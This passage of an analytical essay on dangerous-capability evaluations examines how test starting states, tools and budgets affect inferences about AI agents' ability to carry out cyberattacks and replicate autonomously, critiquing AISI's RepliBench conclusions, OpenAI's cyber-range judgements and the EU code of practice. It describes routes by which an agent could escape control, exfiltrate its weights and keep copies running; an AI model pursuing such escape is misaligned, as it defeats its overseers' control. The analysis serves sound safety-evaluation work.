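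A step may not be necessary if an attacker can reach the same goal another way. An attacker who needs administrator rights on a machine might crack a password or exploit outdated software. If an agent never cracks the password, that shows only that it won't get in that way. Goemans and colleagues try to limit this problem by starting with what they call the easiest risk models, which demand the least sophisticated capabilities. A system that can't manage those probably can't manage harder ones either. But people decide which route counts as easiest, and an agent's strengths may differ from theirs.

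Some routes to harm are also unknown. Goemans and colleagues propose capability tests only for conventional attacks. For new kinds of attack, they would rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the safety case. An earlier guide, *Safety Cases* (2024), points out that an AI system could devise a strategy its testers had missed. A developer might test the system's planning ability to show that this is unlikely.

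The difficulty premise may fail when an agent would have made its own aids before reaching a step. If it would have arrived with a working script, and the evaluator starts it with an empty directory, the test is harder than the real step. A developer could argue that the test may be easier in other ways, such as having weak defences, and that this makes up for the missing script. That argument holds only if defences are what would have stopped the agent. In the web-service example, the agent fails because it doesn't know that the server reboots every night, so weaker defences wouldn't help it.

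Elicitation overlaps with difficulty, because better tools are a form of elicitation but can also be part of the starting state. A missing aid can therefore be hard to classify. Under the guidelines from ARC Evals, a failure counts as real if the agent lacked a fact that matters only for that task, so an agent that didn't know about the nightly reboot really did fail.

But the same guidelines count it as a bug in the task if human testers relied on information that the agent couldn't get. This fits the reboot better, since the agent lacked the information because of the evaluator's choice of starting point. ARC Evals also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. An evaluator who saw the agent write a monitoring script in the previous step, then tested the agent from an empty directory, could hardly declare that.

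An agent that genuinely cannot do a task when tested may become able to do it later. *Safety Cases* requires the developer to argue that this inability will last for as long as the system is deployed, even though the system may learn from use, people may retrain it, and better agent software may appear. The developer can leave a margin of safety for such changes by showing that the agent also fails easier versions of the task.

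### Four possible results

Suppose an evaluator tests a late step from two starting points. The bare one gives the agent only the access it needs, and the generous one adds an expert's tools and notes.

Failing from the bare start is weak evidence that an agent can't do the step. In the web-service example, an agent that can do the step passes 10% of the time from a bare account and 60% of the time with the expert's tools. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the agent can do the step at these rates or can't do it at all. After ten failures from the bare account, there is still a 26% chance that it can. The failures are even weaker evidence about the whole path if the agent would normally arrive with tools of its own.

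Ten failures with the expert's tools would reduce the chance to about 0.01%. Such failures are the strongest evidence of inability that a late-step test can provide, and they also apply to the whole path, because an agent can't complete a path more often than it completes a required step. A generous starting point makes the task easier, so failing from there also provides some margin of safety.

However, these failures are strong evidence that the agent can't do the step only if it used what it was given. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the agent never opens the expert's files in any run, and so does no better than it would from a bare account. The same ten failures then leave a 6.5% chance that it can do the step, hundreds of times higher than if it were certain to open the files. Reading the transcripts can remove most of this doubt with little effort.

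If the agent succeeds only from the generous start, it can finish the step with tools that it may or may not be able to make. A criminal who already has the script could use the agent for this step now. To find out whether the agent could do the step alone, someone would have to test whether it can write the script. A developer who relies on the missing script for safety should also consider how long it will stay missing, since publishing a working version would remove that obstacle for every agent.

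Success from the bare start shows that the agent can do the late step without special help, but not that it can complete the whole path. An agent that passes the late step 90% of the time but the early step 1% of the time completes both in about 0.9% of runs. The developer could therefore still argue from the early step that the agent can't complete the path, but that argument fails against an attacker who can buy the early step's result, such as a stolen login.

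If an agent can do every step, the developer needs a different argument, such as that safeguards would prevent the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that safety cases would shift toward such arguments as systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. OpenAI reached this position with Astra in 2026. Before releasing the model, it said preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sandboxing and monitoring, meant to keep a failure in one layer from leading to harm.

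### AISI's inference from RepliBench

AISI says that a model that can't perform all the RepliBench tasks probably can't replicate autonomously. This inference is important because AISI also suggests that capabilities, rather than motivations, may be the main barrier to replication in the wild. The 2025 models had three main weaknesses, which the table compares with the necessity and difficulty premises. The answers in the table are inferences from AISI's short task descriptions.

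| Weakness in 2025 | Could the agent avoid this step? | Could its own earlier work have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing an identity check | Yes, if it could pay for machines in cryptocurrency | Hardly, because the task was to produce two matching images |
| Getting weights past realistic defences | Only if a model that anyone can download would do instead | Yes, if it had already worked inside the developer's systems and learned how they were arranged |
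| Setting up lasting deployments from scratch | No, although it could choose among many kinds of machine | Yes, because it might already have a setup script that worked on those machines |

The best argument for AISI's inference is that the three weaknesses appeared together, and a single missing script is unlikely to explain them all. An agent that got around the identity check would still have had to keep its copies running, and even then it might not have been able to obtain its own weights.

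The case against AISI's inference is that an agent's earlier work would have helped most with the two steps that are hardest to avoid. AISI reports that models struggled with these steps, not that they failed completely. The inference seems reasonable for the models AISI tested, but most of the evidence is failure or poor performance when the models started with fairly little. The evidence would have been much stronger if the models had also failed to set up a deployment after receiving a tested setup script. The inference doesn't apply to current models, given Opus 4.6's success in Palisade's test.

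### OpenAI's inference from its cyber ranges

In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations, because neither had solved OpenAI's two cyber ranges without being given solver code. The agents succeeded only from a generous start that included this code, so the judgement depends on whether they could have written it themselves. They might have done so during earlier steps, or during the test with a larger budget.

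On the retailer network, the models got stuck at the attack on the shop's web server, which they had to launch from another machine. An agent that had broken into that machine itself might have had a better connection, some scanning scripts and a partial map of the network. But it probably wouldn't have had an attack on the shop ready, because it could reach the shop only from inside the network and would have had little reason to write one before getting there. The lack of aids from earlier steps is therefore not a serious weakness in OpenAI's inference.

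A larger budget might have made more difference. The attack on the shop used a type of flaw that others had already documented. METR, which tested o3 before its release, estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. An expert might well need less time than that to write an attack on a known flaw.

OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound and says that longer runs, further training or different agent software could bring out abilities that its tests missed. If every score is a lower bound, a score of zero doesn't establish inability unless the developer also has reason to think that the true ability isn't much higher.

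OpenAI did have some reasons. The agents could have written the code in any of their runs, and none of them solved either range, even with hints. A larger budget also helps only if the agent uses it well. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested o3 separately, found that the model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and averaged 29% on simulated network attacks.

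OpenAI's judgement was therefore reasonable for agents working alone, but the evidence shows only that they were unlikely to finish with the budget they had. The margin of safety also differed between the two networks. On the retailer network, the models didn't get very far without hints, so they probably needed to improve in several ways. On the smaller network, o4-mini was only one attack away from finishing. OpenAI could have tested that margin by saving the agent's state just before the last attack and then giving it a much larger budget.

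The judgement doesn't cover a human attacker who can write the solver code. Pattern Labs's conclusion is more relevant to that threat. The company expected o3 to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signing is optional, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers that don't follow the code have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026, according to the overview.

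The code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do. It must also match the model's expected use, including the agent software and tools it would have. Evaluators should have enough computing budget for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin for imperfect elicitation.

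OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a California law on frontier AI, treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that practice, ten failures from a bare account shouldn't be enough to clear a model, because they could easily leave a 26% chance that it can do the step.

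The framework's highest cyber tier includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high-level desired goal". Success with solver code wouldn't meet that description, because the agent was given much more than a goal. Failure even with solver code could help rule out that capability. These practices may change, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, a separate document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

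Neither the code's requirements for model evaluations nor OpenAI's account of its risk assessment mentions the state a test should start from. The code's examples of elicitation are computing budgets, rate limits, agent software, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reports with the code, repeats this list. A developer could do well on every item and still start its late-step tests from an empty directory.

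However, the code's more general requirements could cover starting states. It requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results should hold outside the test, and it says readers should interpret the code in light of its purpose. If criminals would give an agent working scripts, a developer that has to match their elicitation should probably do the same when testing the agent.

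Reporting rules would reveal some problems. Signatories must describe their tests and provide at least five random samples, such as transcripts, from each relevant evaluation. If an agent ignored the expert's script in 15 of 50 runs, five random transcripts would include at least one of those runs about 85% of the time.

These rules are harder to apply to tools an agent makes for itself when the threat is loss of control, one of the risks signatories have to assess. If an agent escapes by itself, there is no misuser whose methods the evaluator could match, and escaping isn't part of the model's expected use. The developer would have to infer from the general duty to avoid underestimation that a late-step test should include the tools the agent would have made in the earlier steps.
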